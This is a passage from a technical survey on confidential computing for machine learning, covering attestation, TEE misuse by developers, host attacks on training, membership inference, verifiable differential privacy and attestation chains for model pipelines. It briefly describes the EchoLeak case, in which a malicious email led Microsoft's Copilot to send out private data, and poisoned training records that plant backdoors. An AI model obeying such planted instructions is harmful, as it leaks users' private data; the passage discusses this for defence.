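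The hospital released its key to one machine, but a busy service starts and stops servers all day that all need the same key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* contrasts release by attestation with the usual method in Kubernetes, where a program presents an account identity and receives the secrets that account is allowed to access. The usual method relies on the software that manages the servers to assign identities correctly. With attestation, key release depends on which software is running.

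Because the servers share one key, a single outdated entry in the list of approved measurements can expose it. If the list still includes an old release with a known flaw, an attacker can start that release on a genuine machine, receive the key and use the flaw to extract it. Removing the release from the list stops new servers running it from getting the key, but servers that already have the key keep it until they shut down. If the key has leaked, the company can re-encrypt the weights under a new one, but this does not protect copies of the old file.

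### Which model providers offer it

The largest sellers of access to AI models do not appear to offer this protection as a standard option. In September 2026 Ansari reported, using documentation from 22 May, that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference. Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, which sell access to several companies' models, did not offer it through their programming interfaces, although Google and Amazon both rent out TEEs. Anthropic had published design work on confidential inference in 2025, but its documentation did not describe a service based on it.

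So Google protected some prompts from its phones in a way it did not offer to companies paying for Gemini through Vertex AI. Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that providers could close it in two to three years. Google may move sooner. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on the TPU 8tx, which Google designed for confidential inference. The chip gives Google suitable hardware, but customers would also need a service that lets them check the attestation.

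Without attestation, customers depend on the provider's retention rules. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs for 30 days by default to monitor abuse, and offers stricter settings, including one that retains no data. Abuse monitoring may be one reason providers hesitate to offer confidential services, since their staff could not read prompts. Google's policy filter shows that automatic checks can run inside the protected environment, but staff would find it harder to investigate a suspicious case. Customers who need attestation now can use a smaller company such as Tinfoil, or run an open-weight model on a rented confidential GPU, usually with a modest loss of speed.

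### What an observer can still learn

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its length. Suppose an app asks a model whether an email is urgent, and the model answers "Yes" or "No". The encrypted answers differ in length by one character, so anyone watching the network can tell them apart. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's service did not pad its messages to hide their length. They judged this leak minor in most cases but recommended padding for sensitive uses. The timing of requests also reveals when emails and calls arrive if a phone requests a summary of each one on arrival.

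Timing can also link a request to a device, despite the relay and the blind signatures. Google's signing server knows which device asked for a token, and another server sees the request that follows. If only one device asked for a token in the second before a request arrived, an insider who can see both records knows who sent it. If 500 did, a guess has a 1 in 500 chance of being right. Google argues that its many users provide enough noise, which is reasonable for ordinary requests, but someone who regularly uploads very large documents stands out. The auditors called timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system, because a single insider could attempt the attack and would probably go unnoticed.

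Cloudflare and Fastly operate the relay for Google and see the user's address but not the prompt. If either company worked with Google, for instance under a court order, the two could match prompts to users.

Logs can accidentally carry private data out of the protected environment. Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging, and only fields that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave. Google keeps ordinary logs but removes any text that is not a fixed part of the program. During the audit, Google staff crashed three programs while sharing their screen, and no copy of the memory appeared. The crash tool did show the programs' error messages, but the auditors had to accept Google's assurance that these never contain user data. The auditors also looked briefly at more than 370 internal services that the protected programs may contact. Google's restrictions on these connections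 help prevent accidents, but a malicious program could ignore them.

### Agents and the tools they call

An AI agent has many more reasons to send data out of the TEE. Suppose a user asks an assistant inside a TEE to find a cancer specialist and book an appointment. The assistant sends a search query to one company and the patient's name and symptoms to another. Both receive the data unencrypted, and the attestation that the user's phone checked covers neither of them.

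Forough and colleagues describe where the TEE boundary usually falls for a single agent. The TEE can hold the language model, the agent's working memory, its passwords and the code that decides which tools it may use. The document stores the agent searches, other external storage and the tools are outside the TEE or only partly protected. A search can reveal what the user is asking about even if the stored documents are encrypted, because the query or the list of returned documents may be visible to the store.

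Data coming back can also be dangerous. In the 2025 EchoLeak attack, which Forough and colleagues cite, one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out private data without any user action. Running Copilot in a TEE would not by itself have prevented this, because the attack used Copilot's normal ability to read email.

Attestation is still useful here because a tool can require it before accepting a command, and a key service can withhold a password until the agent proves that it is running the approved policy code. That code can block the agent from sending medical details to a search engine, and the host cannot switch it off unnoticed. Agents that work together may run in different TEEs, so each has to verify the others and confirm that messages are recent and come from the claimed sender. Forough and colleagues found no established framework that combines all these checks for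 agents in production.

### How developers misuse TEEs

All these designs assume that the program inside the TEE handles its secrets properly. In *What You Trust Is Insecure*, Niu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on open-source software. They found 1,547 GitHub projects that mentioned SGX or TrustZone. After removing tutorials, projects with fewer than ten stars and projects without real TEE code, they had 241, of which 149 used SGX and 92 used TrustZone. Two researchers inspected each project's code by hand, and a third checked their results.

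They found insecure practices in 61 projects, or 25.3%:

| Problem | Projects |
|---|---|
| Keys or encryption starting values written into the code | 25 |
| Secrets printed in logs | 19 |
| No proper check of incoming data | 11 |
| No adequate check of who is calling, or of attestation | 6 |

The counts add up to exactly 61, although Niu and colleagues write that several problems often occurred in the same project. They may have counted each project only under its main problem, which would make the individual counts too low.

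One of their examples shows how a small mistake can defeat the hardware. A project called BI-SGX encrypts data with AES-GCM, a standard method that needs a new starting value for every message. BI-SGX used zeros every time. With the same key and starting value, AES-GCM combines every message with the same stream of bits, s. If p₁ and p₂ are two messages, c₁ and c₂ are their encrypted forms and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, then

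c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ s) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

An attacker who knows one message can therefore work out the other, up to the length of the shorter message, without learning the key.

Developers also often avoided the cryptographic functions supplied with the TEE. In 78 projects, including PPFL, they wrote their own or imported others. This can introduce errors and side channels, though it is not always a mistake. Niu and colleagues attribute the practice partly to unclear documentation and to official toolkits that lack functions developers need.

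The sample includes 28 projects that protect AI models, but the study does not report their rate of insecure practices separately. It covers no confidential virtual machines or GPUs and no commercial services, whose code is usually private and may get more review. Some mistakes would be less likely in a confidential virtual machine, where developers do not have to split a program in two, but a key written into the code or printed in a log would be just as exposed there.

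## What stays exposed when only one stage is protected

Suppose a hospital rents a server to build a diagnostic model from its patients' records. The server cleans the records, trains the model and runs it for doctors at other clinics, who send in scans of new patients. The hospital does not trust the host and can put only one of these stages inside a TEE. Assume the TEE itself works perfectly.

If the hospital protects only preparation, the host cannot read the records or change a label while the filter runs, but it can do both during training, when the cleaned records are in ordinary memory. If the hospital protects only training, the host can read the records during preparation and the finished weights during inference. If the hospital protects only inference, the host cannot read the new scans, but it could have copied the records and the weights earlier.

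| Attack | Only preparation protected | Only training protected | Only inference protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host reads the patients' records | Possible in training | Possible in preparation | Possible in both |
| Host poisons the data | Possible after preparation | Possible before training | Possible |
| A supplier submits poisoned records | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Host alters the training run | Possible | Stopped, with one exception described below | Possible |
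| Host copies the weights | Possible | Possible after deployment | Possible in training |
| Host reconstructs records or infers private characteristics | Possible from gradients and weights | Possible from the deployed weights | Possible from gradients and weights |
| Host reads new patients' scans | Possible | Possible | Stopped |
| Host replaces the model's answers | Possible | Possible | Stopped if the TEE signs each answer |
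| Users find out who was in the training data | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Users copy the model's behaviour with queries | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Protecting only the preparation stage does not completely stop any of these attacks, because the host can carry them out in the next stage, and it needs to see a record only once to copy it.

### Bad inputs, swapped files and faked answers

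A protected stage still accepts whatever the previous stage produces. A model trained inside a TEE will still learn a backdoor from poisoned records, and a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough. Spoczynski and colleagues list several ways this can happen. A computing provider can poison the data while curating it, and a model repository can distribute a model or dataset that does not match its signature. The two can also collude, with one supplying the bad file and the other accepting it. A developer might also lie about which data or software went into a model.

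The files that pass between stages are a second weak point, because securing them requires a trusted program in both stages. When training ends, the TEE can encrypt the weights, but the next stage needs the key. If that stage runs on an ordinary server, it has no attested program to receive the key, so the host gets it and can copy the weights. The hospital can also record the hash of the model that left the TEE, but an unprotected server can report that hash while running a different model.

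The third weak point is the result. If the model correctly reports a tumour and the host changes the answer to "healthy" before it reaches the doctor, the doctor is unlikely to notice, because both answers are plausible. Mo and colleagues suggest that the TEE sign its predictions. The signature should also cover the scan, or the host could send back a genuine answer about another patient. Faked answers may also become training labels if the hospital later retrains the model on the cases it has handled.

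### A host that only pauses threads

The exception in the table concerns a host that leaves the data and the program unchanged. *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) showed that such a host can damage a model just by deciding when parts of the training program run.

The attack works on asynchronous training, in which several threads update the same weights without waiting for one another. An enclave protects the threads' memory, but the host's operating system still decides when each thread runs. Training usually starts with a high learning rate and lowers it later, in these experiments from 0.1 to 0.001. The simplest version of the attack uses that change:

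1. The host pauses one thread early on, while its learning rate is 0.1.
2. The other threads carry on until the rate is 0.001 and the model is accurate.
3. The host resumes the paused thread, which applies its next update at the old rate. A gradient of 2 should now move a weight by 0.002, but this thread moves it by 0.2.
4. The host repeats this if necessary and then ends the thread. Training is over, so the model cannot recover.

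The host can do this without reading anything, and the dataset still matches its hash and the program still passes attestation. In tests on a ResNet-18 model with over 90% accuracy, a few such updates could reduce its accuracy to what it was before training.

A second version of the attack pushes the model towards a class that the host chooses. The host can see which images a thread loads by watching the enclave's requests for memory pages, but it must also know each image's class. It pauses a thread that happens to have drawn many images of the target class, and releases it at the end. With batches of 64 images, two such threads made the model choose the target class 26% to 37% of the time, depending on the class, instead of about 10%.

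These results come from two separate experiments. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues measured the damage in ordinary PyTorch, a machine learning library, by applying the harmful updates directly to a trained model. They also ran a simplified program, which did not train a usable model, on a real SGX processor and confirmed that the host could pause the threads and count the images. They did not damage a full model inside an enclave, but the two experiments together make the attack credible.

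Developers can block both versions by making the threads wait for one another at the end of each pass through the data. Another defence is to keep the learning rate on a central server, so that pausing the server stops all training. Chiron left the learning rate with each worker, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider it vulnerable to every version of the attack. This gives some support to Zobaed and Salehi, who did not credit Chiron with protecting integrity.

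A third version uses outdated weights instead of an outdated learning rate, and it gets past both defences but needs many more threads. Fully synchronous training, in which every worker finishes a step before any starts the next, should not be vulnerable to these attacks, because pausing one worker only makes the others wait.

### Why a perfect TEE does not stop membership inference

If the hospital trained its model only on cancer patients' records, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person had cancer.

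Models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones, and membership inference exploits the difference. The attacker submits a person's scan and sees the probability p that the model assigns to the correct diagnosis. The usual loss, −ln p, is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.22 when p is 0.80. A simple attack guesses that the record was in the training data whenever the loss is below a threshold such as 0.05. Better attacks also account for some records being easy for any model to classify.

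The attacker's guess depends only on the scan, the diagnosis and the model's answer. A TEE guarantees that the answer comes from the model, so the attacker makes the same guess with or without the TEE. The TEE can keep the host from seeing the doctors' queries and answers, but the host can still sign up as an ordinary user and query the model.

The hospital can reduce the leak by returning only a label, but even a label can reveal information, for example when the model classifies an unusual record correctly.

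### How much access to the weights helps

Hiding the weights would still be worthwhile if access to them made membership inference much easier, but researchers disagree about whether it does. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) derived the best possible attack under certain assumptions about how training distributes the weights. That attack uses the model only to compute the loss, so under those assumptions an attacker who can see the loss gains nothing from also seeing the weights. Mo and colleagues take a similar view, and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes attacks without the weights as nearly as effective as attacks with them.

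Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that the 2019 result does not hold for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. They proved that the best attack needs the weights. They also designed an attack that uses the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, which an outsider cannot calculate from the model's answers alone. *LeakBoost* (2026) likewise says that attackers with full access typically get stronger signals.

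The experiments on split models described earlier do not settle how large the difference is, because putting the whole model in a TEE hid the confidence scores as well as the weights. Without both, the attackers could only guess. Suri and colleagues' proof is still a good reason to hide the weights, but the hospital also needs a defence against what the model's answers reveal.

### Adding noise that limits the leak

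Differential privacy provides such a defence. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one patient's record, and let M be a training procedure that includes random noise. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Now let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "this patient was in the data". The definition then limits how often the attacker can be right:

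true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. An attacker who wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members can therefore correctly identify at most about 0.74% of members. The limit applies to the finished model, so it holds even if the attacker has the weights.

The usual method applies the gradient clipping described earlier to each patient's gradient gᵢ, with a limit C. It then adds up the clipped gradients in a batch of B records and adds random noise z before updating the model:

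g̃ = (1/B) · (Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + z), where z has standard deviation σC

The noise added for differential privacy makes the model less accurate, so the company training it has a reason to add too little. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) cites an audit of Apple's differential privacy software that found one component running with the protection switched off. A TEE can prove that the agreed procedure ran, but running everything inside a CPU's TEE is slow, and older GPUs have no TEE of their own.

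Ge and colleagues therefore leave the heavy computation on an ordinary GPU and check it from a confidential virtual machine:

1. The GPU computes and clips the gradients, averages them and sends the result to the TEE.
2. The TEE rejects any average longer than C. It also secretly decides, with probability p, whether to recompute the whole step.
3. Only then does the TEE reveal the seed for the noise, so the GPU cannot choose a gradient that cancels it.
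4. Both sides add the same noise and update their copies of the model. The TEE carries out the selected checks in the background and certifies the model only if all of them succeed.

As in TrustFL, the TEE has to tolerate small rounding differences. It keeps a running total of those it finds and stops training if the total grows too large.

### What the guarantee costs

If the TEE checks each step with probability p and the company cheats in M steps, the TEE catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. With p = 10%, the TEE catches cheating in 50 steps 99.5% of the time. Checking at that rate made training on language tasks 4.4% to 14.9% slower than ordinary differentially private training on the same GPU. Doing all the work in the processor's TEE took 8 to 9.2 times as long.

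Checks slowed training much more on the image task, so Ge and colleagues checked a smaller share of steps. Checking 2% of steps added 13% to the training time and would catch at least one of 50 dishonest steps about 64% of the time. Checking 5% added 30.6% and would raise that chance to about 92%.

The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem than the time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the model's accuracy fell from 92.4% without noise to 72.2% at ε = 8, 65.8% at ε = 4 and 53.5% at ε = 2. This loss comes from differential privacy and would be the same without a TEE.

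Training with differential privacy at ε = 2 stopped the attacks. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, one attack identified 1.14% of the ordinary model's training examples, more than ε = 2 allows. For the model trained at ε = 2, it identified 0.09%, no better than guessing.

The guarantee is weaker if some cheating goes unnoticed. Ge and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, M dishonest steps out of T, with N training records, multiply ε by about

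√(1 + (M/T)(4N² − 1))

In a training run with 50,000 records and 5,000 steps, a single dishonest step multiplies ε by about 1,400, which leaves no useful privacy guarantee. Checking 5% of steps would miss it 95% of the time. Ge and colleagues argue that such a step would expose one person without making the model more accurate, so a company that only wants a better model has no reason to take it. In their tests, 50 dishonest steps meant to improve accuracy raised it by less than one percentage point on every task but one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. But the incentive to cheat depends on the settings. At ε = 8, cheating in 120 steps raised accuracy on the image task from 72.2% to as much as 85.4%.

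This design also leaves the records visible to the host, because the ordinary GPU holds all of them. It would suit a hospital that trains on its own older GPUs and wants to prove to patients or a regulator that it added the noise. On a rented server, the hospital needs the GPU inside the TEE as well. Noise in the finished model does not protect the records from a host that sees the gradients before the noise is added, because the host can reconstruct records from those gradients.

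### Protecting both the processing and the release

According to *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026), the European Health Data Space law requires researchers both to process sensitive records in a secure environment and to release only anonymised results. The paper's system trains decision trees on tabular data inside a TEE and uses differential privacy to protect the results. *MammothDP* reports that simply putting a differentially private program inside a TEE can undo the privacy guarantee in two ways.

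Training time is one thing that stays exposed. Adding a record makes training take slightly longer, and the host can measure that. In a demonstration with ε = 0.1, the running time alone let an attacker detect an extra record 29% of the time, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Under the formula above, the detection rate could be at most about 0.22%. The datasets contained about three records each, so one more made an unusually large difference, but the example shows that the guarantee covers only the output.

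Kirschte and colleagues rewrote the program so that its steps do not depend on the data. They also had the data owners add a random number of dummy records to hide the true total. In one setting, this adds about 10,000 records on average, which makes a dataset of 120,000 records only 8% larger but a dataset of 1,300 almost nine times as large.

The host can also restore an old copy of the TEE's saved state and run the same computation again. Each run draws fresh noise, so averaging 100 runs reduces the noise to a tenth. An earlier system, ElephantDP, stops extra results from being released but still lets the host repeat the computation and time it. MammothDP records each new request outside the TEE before the computation starts. After a crash, it can repeat only the last request, using the same random numbers.

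Removing the timing differences made training take 1.6 to 69.4 times as long. Even so, training one tree on a million records took about 8 seconds, so 6,000 trees would take roughly 13 hours. Trying out many settings on the private data would leak information, so MammothDP fixes most settings in advance and uses the already noisy results to decide when to stop adding trees. This was more accurate than fixing the number of trees on both datasets that required predicting a number. For classifying records, it helped only when the privacy requirement was strict. The system does not handle images, so the hospital could use it for laboratory results but not for scans.

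### When one protected stage is enough

Mo and colleagues warn that protecting only training and inference could be "fruitless labor". The hospital's case largely supports this warning, because the same untrusted host runs every stage. Protecting only those two stages could be worthwhile if the hospital can trust whoever runs the others.

Suppose the hospital cleans its records in its own building and rents the server only for training. The TEE encrypts the finished model with the hospital's key, and the hospital runs the model on its own machines. The host never handles the records or the weights outside the TEE, and it never sees new scans or the model's answers. Protecting training alone then stops every host attack in the table, provided the training is synchronous. Poisoned records from a supplier and leaks to users are still possible, but the users are the hospital's own doctors, many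 of whom may already have access to the records.

Protecting inference alone can be enough when the model is public. A hospital that runs a freely available model on a rented server has no weights to hide and has contributed no training data, so it needs to protect only the new scans and the model's answers. The model could contain a backdoor, but that risk would also exist on the hospital's own computers. Protecting only data preparation is useful when a buyer will do its own training and only wants proof that the supplier ran the agreed filter.

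Mo and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they credit many single-customer systems in their survey with stopping every confidentiality attack. Their warning is therefore too broad as a general rule, though it does apply when organisations that distrust one another run different stages of a project.

Protecting one stage can also help against weaker attackers. An intruder who breaks into the host for one day in the middle of a three-week training run gets nothing if the run is inside a TEE, but the host's owner, who has access at every stage, can wait for an unprotected one.

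Protecting every stage would still leave the model exposed to attacks by its users. Atlas covers the lifecycle from data preparation to deployment, but its threat model excludes membership inference and copying the model through queries, which Spoczynski and colleagues leave to other defences. A hospital that opens its model to outside clinics would need to limit what the model's answers reveal, however well it protected the machines.

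## Linking the stages with chains of attestations

Suppose the hospital now runs every stage inside a TEE. The prepared data and the weights still pass through the host's disks between stages, and each attestation report covers only one stage. Encryption stops the host from reading the files, but a regulator may also want evidence that the model in use was trained on the data the hospital describes and passed the tests it reports. An attestation chain provides this evidence by having each stage sign the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A verifier then checks that the hashes of one stage's outputs match those of the next stage's inputs.

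### A chain for a small pipeline

Take three TEEs that prepare the scans, train the model and evaluate it. Each signs a report:

R₁ = Sign(P₁, H(raw scans), H(prepared data))
R₂ = Sign(P₂, H(prepared data), H(model))
R₃ = Sign(P₃, H(model), H(test set), score)

P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the measurements of the three programs. Real hashes usually have at least 64 hexadecimal digits, but four are enough for an example:

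| Report | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| R₁, preparation | Raw scans: 3f1a | Prepared data: 7c20 |
| R₂, training | Prepared data: 7c20 | Model: b95e |
| R₃, evaluation | Model: b95e; test set: 04d8 | Score: 91% |

The regulator checks the three signatures and compares the programs' measurements with an approved list. It then checks that the prepared data have the same hash, 7c20, in R₁ and R₂, and that the model has the same hash, b95e, in R₂ and R₃. The score therefore belongs to a model that the approved training program made from properly prepared data. A deployed server can extend the chain by signing b95e together with each answer.

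Suppose the host replaces the prepared data with a poisoned copy whose hash is 1d43. The training TEE hashes what it receives, so R₂ contains 1d43 and does not match R₁. The host cannot edit the report without the signing key. The host could make R₁ and R₂ agree by running the approved preparation program on poisoned scans, but the hash of the raw scans would differ from the 3f1a that the hospital signed when it supplied them. The host could also present R₂ from an earlier, honest run, but the model in that report would differ from the one in R₃.

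If a program hashes the file and later reads it from disk again for training, the host can supply the clean copy first and the poisoned copy second, and every report will still match. The program therefore has to hash the same bytes it trains on, which is easy with a small file but harder with a dataset that does not fit in memory.

### Laminator: one enclave for each kind of claim

Developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's training data, test results and limitations. Readers usually have to trust that the card is accurate. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) used SGX enclaves to make such claims verifiable. They call the method property attestation, because each report attests to a fact about a model or dataset, as well as to which software ran.

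Laminator has four enclaves. The first computes statistics about a dataset, such as the proportion of women in it. The second trains the model and signs the hashes of the data, settings, architecture and finished weights. The third measures accuracy, fairness or robustness, and the fourth signs each prediction together with the hashes of the input and the model. Each enclave hashes a file as it loads it into memory, so an attacker can't supply one copy for hashing and another for use.

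The verifier accepts a claim only if the signature is genuine and the verifier's template for that enclave lists the claim among the facts it may attest. The enclave for dataset statistics therefore cannot attest to a model's accuracy. Developers can add a new kind of claim by writing a Python script, but somebody the verifier trusts has to approve it first.

Some facts are impossible to compute, such as where a dataset came from or whether it suits a medical task. Duddu and colleagues leave these to outside certifiers, who sign a statement about a dataset identified by its hash. The verifier combines this signed statement with the enclaves' reports and must trust the certifier as well as the chip maker.

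Laminator's extra hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to training time and 0.35% to the time needed to measure accuracy. The baseline was the same work already running inside SGX, without a GPU. The largest model had fewer than 15 million parameters, and a text classifier with 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train. Attestation therefore added little time, but the results do not establish that training a large model in SGX is practical.

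For single predictions, however, producing a hardware-signed report can take much longer than the prediction. With the smallest model, a prediction took 0.75 milliseconds and the report added almost 30. To avoid this delay, an enclave can create its own signing key, have the hardware attest the key once, and then sign predictions in software. The paper gives the remaining overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but it was actually 17% to 117%, based on the times listed with those figures. For the smallest model, the overhead was 0.88 milliseconds on top of 0.75.

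### Atlas: signed records in a public log

Software developers already keep similar records. As *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) explains, in-toto links signed records of the steps that produce a program, SLSA grades how trustworthy such records are, and Sigstore makes signing routine for open-source software. Atlas, the framework by Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs, applies these ideas to machine learning and adds TEEs. Each stage works as follows:

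1. A small program called the attestation client hashes every dataset, model and settings file that the stage takes in, and asks a verification service to check them.
2. The stage runs inside a TEE, while the client records the operations and settings.
3. The client hashes the outputs and signs a record of the whole transformation with a key generated in the TEE.
4. It adds the record to a transparency log.

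Each signed record also contains the hash of the record for every input that passed verification. In the hospital's pipeline, the training report would become

R₂ = Sign(P₂, H(prepared data), H(model), H(R₁))

The extra hash identifies the preparation run as well as the file it produced. A verifier who starts with the finished model can follow these hashes back to the raw data.

The log arranges the records in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs down to a single root, as TrustFL does with its saved models. If h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of four records, then

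root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

To prove that the third record is in the log, the operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), and anyone can recompute the root. Such a proof needs only about 20 hashes for a log with a million records. Changing an old record would change the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root could detect the change. Anyone can also use the log to check which version of a model is the newest, provided the operator shows everyone the same log. Atlas assumes that the operator is honest.

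The verification service first checks that the expected parties signed the records and that the file has the expected hash. It then checks the TEE's evidence about how the pipeline ran, and finally traces the file's history as far back as the verifier's policy requires. A policy that goes back only one step could accept a model even if someone poisoned its data two steps earlier.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning pipelines. One adapted BERT, a language model often used to classify text, and continued through to deployment. The other adapted the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, using two base models of about 2 billion parameters on Intel Xeon processors. Training overhead stayed below 8%, and in the BERT pipeline most of it came from creating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, though caching earlier results cut it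 by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call the performance tests preliminary and give no running times, so readers cannot tell how the overhead would change with a larger model.

Atlas excludes side channels, physical attacks and attacks through a deployed model's answers. It also lacks full attestation of GPUs. The prototype protects data moving between the processor and the GPU, but the evidence does not cover what the GPU does with the data. For convenience, the prototype runs the verification service inside the computing provider's client, so a customer who distrusts the provider should repeat the checks elsewhere.

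### Eight kinds of evidence for language models

*PAL*M* extends Laminator's approach to large language models. It runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 and includes the GPU's own attestation in the evidence whenever an operation uses the GPU. It defines eight properties, each linking the inputs of one operation to its outputs:

| Operation | Inputs in the evidence | Outputs in the evidence |
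|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Original dataset | Prepared dataset |
| Attribute distribution | Dataset | Statistics, such as word frequencies |
| Measurement binding | Dataset | Two different kinds of hash of that dataset |
| Training | Architecture, settings, tokenizer and training data | Trained model |
| Optimisation, such as fine-tuning or quantisation | Original model, tokenizer, settings, method and any extra data or adapter | New model |
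| Evaluation | Model, tokenizer and test data | Score |
| Single inference | Prompt, model and tokenizer | Answer |
| Chat session | Latest prompt, model and tokenizer | Latest answer and the conversation so far |

The evidence contains hashes of the model and data, so a developer can keep both secret. A verifier links the operations by matching these hashes, as in the hospital's pipeline. If a developer fine-tunes a model and then quantises it, the fine-tuned model's hash must appear as the output in the fine-tuning report and as the input in the quantisation report.

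### Hashing a dataset in any order

Training datasets can be too large for a virtual machine's memory. The Pile, a public text collection, exceeds 800 GB. Training software therefore leaves the data on disk, which the host controls, and fetches records in random order. If the software hashed the whole file before training, the host could supply one copy for hashing and another for training. Hashing records in the order they arrive would produce a different result for every random order.

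*PAL*M* uses a multiset hash, which depends on which records the program read and how often, but not on their order:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^m(b) mod q

Here M is the collection of records, h(b) turns record b into a number, m(b) is how many times the program read it, and q is a large prime. The order does not matter because multiplication gives the same result in any order. The prototype uses a prime of 2,048 bits, but 101 is enough for an example. Suppose three records have the values 5, 7 and 11:

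5 × 7 × 11 = 385, which is 82 modulo 101

Reading the records in the order 11, 5, 7 also gives 82. If the host replaces the record whose value is 7 with a poisoned one whose value is 8, the product is 440, or 36 modulo 101, so the verifier sees the mismatch.

Hashing only the contents would let the host change the order in which the model learns from the records. The host could return record 3 when the program asks for record 1, and later record 1 when it asks for record 3. The product would still be 82 because the program would read the same three records. The order can affect properties such as how fairly a model treats different groups.

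Before hashing each record, the system therefore joins it to the index that the program requested. The values 5, 7 and 11 then belong to "record 1 at position 1", "record 2 at position 2" and "record 3 at position 3", and their product is 385, or 82 modulo 101. If records 1 and 3 are exchanged, the program instead hashes "record 3 at position 1" and "record 1 at position 3", which have unrelated values. If these are 20 and 6, the product is 20 × 7 × 6 = 840, or 32 modulo 101, and the mismatch with 82 reveals the exchange.

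With this method, the program must read every record exactly once, or the result won't match. For operations that use only part of a dataset, a Merkle tree can replace the multiset hash, but this requires several hashes for each record.

If a dataset's supplier has published only an ordinary hash, measurement binding computes both kinds of hash from the same data inside the TEE and signs them together. This took about five and a half minutes for 1% of BookCorpus, a collection of text from novels. At that rate the full collection would take more than nine hours, but the owner has to do it only once.

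### One request on TDX and an H100

The host first starts the virtual machine, and the TDX module, Intel's software for isolating such machines, measures it. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys, as described earlier for confidential GPUs. A request then runs as follows:

1. A customer or auditor sends the name of the operation, a challenge and any inputs. The challenge shows when the request was made. The host saves everything to disk.
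2. The virtual machine loads the inputs, all at once or record by record, and hashes them as they arrive.
3. The processor and GPU carry out the operation. The virtual machine hashes the outputs and collects the GPU's signed evidence about its firmware and settings.
4. The virtual machine passes the operation's name, the challenge and the hashes to the TDX module. The processor combines them with the virtual machine's measurement in a report, and authenticates it with a key that software cannot read.
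5. A small SGX enclave on the same machine confirms that the report is authentic and signs it for use elsewhere.
6. The verifier checks the signature, the challenge and the measurements of both chips. It then compares the data and model hashes with values from an authority it trusts.

The verifier does not have to be online during the operation, so one signed report can serve many customers. The challenge is therefore usually a timestamp. For a model's answers, the verifier can instead publish random challenges that soon expire, which makes it harder for a provider to run a prompt many times and submit only the best answer.

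The researchers also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on security protocols, and confirmed that the modelled protocol met the security goals they had set. The model assumes that the GPU and the virtual machine have already connected securely, and that the hardware works as intended.

### What the measurements cost

*PAL*M* reports its overheads as shares of the total running time, which makes them look smaller than a customer might expect. Computing statistics for a dataset on disk took 332 minutes without the system and 577 with it. The paper calls this an overhead of 42.5%, because the extra 245 minutes are 42.5% of 577, but the increase over the original time is 74%. The table gives increases over the original time, with any datasets kept on disk.

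| Operation | Without measurement | With measurement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics for BookCorpus | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Preprocessing 1% of BookCorpus | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Quantising Llama 3.1 | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
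| Single inference with Llama 3.1 | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts with Llama 3.1 | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

The abstract gives an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, but the paper's results reach 11.39% of the total time for the chat session, or about 13% of the original time. All the original times come from a machine that already used TDX, so a customer moving from unprotected hardware would also see the slowdown from the confidential virtual machine and GPU.

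The multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the operation. This adds little to fine-tuning Llama 3.1, which needs 311 milliseconds of computation per record, but it is a large share of the total time when computing statistics, which needs only 3.75 milliseconds. A version based on elliptic curves cut the measurement overhead by about 47%, but its running time depends on the data, so it is unsuitable for private records.

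Loading the dataset into protected memory avoids nearly all of this overhead. Computing the BookCorpus statistics then took 339.16 minutes, compared with a baseline of 339.09. BookCorpus took up less than 6 GB of the virtual machine's 128 GB of memory, so it didn't need to stay on disk. The multiset hash is useful mainly for datasets that exceed the available memory.

### When the software changes after launch

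These reports combine a measurement of the software at launch with hashes that the software computes later. If an attacker exploits a bug in the running program, both can stay correct while the result is false. Popular machine learning libraries have had such bugs, including some that let a malicious model file run code when loaded. After the program has hashed an approved model, an attacker could change the weights in memory or have other code produce the output.

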